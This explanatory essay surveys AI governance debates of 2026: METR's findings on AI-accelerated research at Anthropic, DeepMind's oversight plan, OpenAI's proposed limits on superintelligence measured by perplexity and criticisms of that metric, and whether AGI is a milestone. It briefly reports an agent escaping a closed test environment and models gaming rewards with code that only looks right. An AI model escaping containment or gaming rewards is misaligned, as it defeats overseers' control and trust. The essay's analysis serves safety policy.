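METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed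 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects such a speed-up.

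Letting a threshold take effect on a forecast is an improvement, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits until it has measured the ability will be late. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test result. In this case they also could not check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

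The dispute also shows that people can still argue over a precise threshold. Nothing special happens when research becomes exactly twice as fast, and a measurement that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But everyone involved was arguing about the same quantity, and they resolved the argument in a few months, whereas people who argue about whether AGI has arrived are often discussing different things.

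### Why human level still matters for supervision

In October 2026 METR published a review of another part of the August report, which covered misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

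If people are safe only because models have limited capabilities, they will lose that protection as models improve. A developer can reduce the danger from biology questions by blocking them, but it cannot block the general competence that would make a misaligned model hard to contain, because that competence is what it sells. This is the best argument for paying attention to how AI's overall abilities compare with people's.

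Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), covers AI at the "exceptional" level of the DeepMind grid, which is comparable to the top 1% of skilled adults. Rohin Shah, who had earlier summarized Drexler's services model, wrote the plan with colleagues. They assume that human ability does not limit AI progress, because machines are already superhuman at some tasks and they see no reason why the same should not happen at others.

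This assumption affects the methods they choose. Developers often train a model by having people judge its answers, which works as long as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If reviewers do not understand a program the model writes, they may reward it for code that only looks right, and the model may learn to write more of it. So Shah and colleagues want AI to help with the judging, for instance by having two copies of a model argue about an answer and point out each other's mistakes to a person. In case this fails, they also propose monitoring models and restricting what they can access, as a company might with an employee it does not fully trust.

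They also assume that progress will be roughly continuous, which keeps the plan workable. If AI does not suddenly leap far ahead as developers add computation and effort, researchers can test a method on one generation of models and fix it before the next.

The relevant human level here is the supervisor's ability at a particular task. A model may write programs that nobody at the company can check while still making mistakes about contracts that any junior lawyer would spot. Supervision would then fail for programming first, whether or not the model counted as an AGI. Shah and colleagues also use capability tests to decide when a model needs protection against misuse. Most of their plan could start before AGI exists, one task at a time, even though it has AGI in its title.

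### A limit on how far AI can exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman used human level more directly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. This is a large concession, because for years the usual hope was that alignment would make control unnecessary.

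Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

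As a yardstick OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one piece at a time (a piece is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to the piece that actually comes next. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the probabilities for four pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

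Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, is not capped at 100% as test scores are, and can be measured before training ends. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures in response to OpenAI's, but he argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

He mainly objects that it leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach it to solve problems and work as an assistant. Loss measures only the pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

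The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the improvement between the two models, including the models that learned to reason through hard mathematics.

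In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate the gap. Among those trained to reason, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

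Kaplan also objects that the limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because a model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. Laboratories could also spend the waiting time inventing better training methods, then jump ahead once the limit loosened.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the AI Futures Project's Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a developer building a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z it encountered, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit, even if it were extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

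Even honest companies would have trouble comparing figures, because their models divide text into different pieces. In the example above, a model divided a passage into four pieces, gave it a probability of 1/256 and had a perplexity of 4. If another model gives the same passage the same probability but divides it into eight pieces, its perplexity is 256^(1/8), or 2. Its score looks much better, although it predicted the passage equally well. Using an agreed text and correcting for its length would remove this problem, though differences in training data would remain.

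Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Language models overtook people at this years ago, when they were still worse than people at most useful work, so perplexity can't show how far a model exceeds people in the abilities OpenAI is worried about. OpenAI's other suggestion, to ask whether people can still monitor the model, is vaguer but much more relevant.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think the limit would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer to also restrict research on better training methods. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, in which case limiting pretraining alone might not hold AI back for long.

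### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the attention to AGI is a mistake. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, after some commentators had declared OpenAI's o3 an AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test in 1945 was unmistakable and whose power did not depend on businesses learning to use it. AI has its effects as companies adopt it and reorganize their work, which may take decades even if the technology is ready. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity.

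They conclude that an announcement of AGI would not help anyone decide what to do, whether a business making plans or a government choosing a safety measure. A system that counts as AGI because of what it can do may have no immediate effects. If the definition depends on effects instead, people will recognize AGI only after those effects have occurred.

The Microsoft contract supports them, since the companies got on better once their payments no longer depended on AGI. Governments' response to September's announcements does too, since none introduced a rule on the grounds that AGI had supposedly arrived.

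METR's evidence of faster research is a harder test for the claim that adoption takes decades, because in the industry that matters most for how fast AI improves, it took months. Adoption is slow when it involves many organizations with old equipment, nervous customers and regulators. An AI laboratory has few of those obstacles, and its staff can use a new model the day it is ready. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

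The rest of the economy may not follow. Suppose it takes four years to invent a new kind of AI and ten more for other businesses to reorganize around it. Doubling the pace of research only cuts the total from fourteen years to twelve. METR's estimate is also about well-defined tasks, and may be a poor guide to work whose results are hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and law firms even if they are wrong about AI laboratories.

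The acceleration also did not begin at a milestone. METR did not need to decide whether Anthropic's models were AGI, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not suggest that everything changed on a particular date. On this point the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well, but it is evidence against the conclusion some readers might draw from them, that there will be plenty of time to react.

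Slow adoption is also little protection against misuse. A new medicine helps millions of people only after factories, doctors and insurers change how they work, but a single group that adopts a model early could use it to start an epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society should become more resilient by building better defences against disease and cyberattack, whatever their source. That seems right, and governments could begin without knowing when AGI will arrive. But building vaccine factories and repairing old software takes years, so governments would still need some idea of how soon a model might give an amateur expert help.
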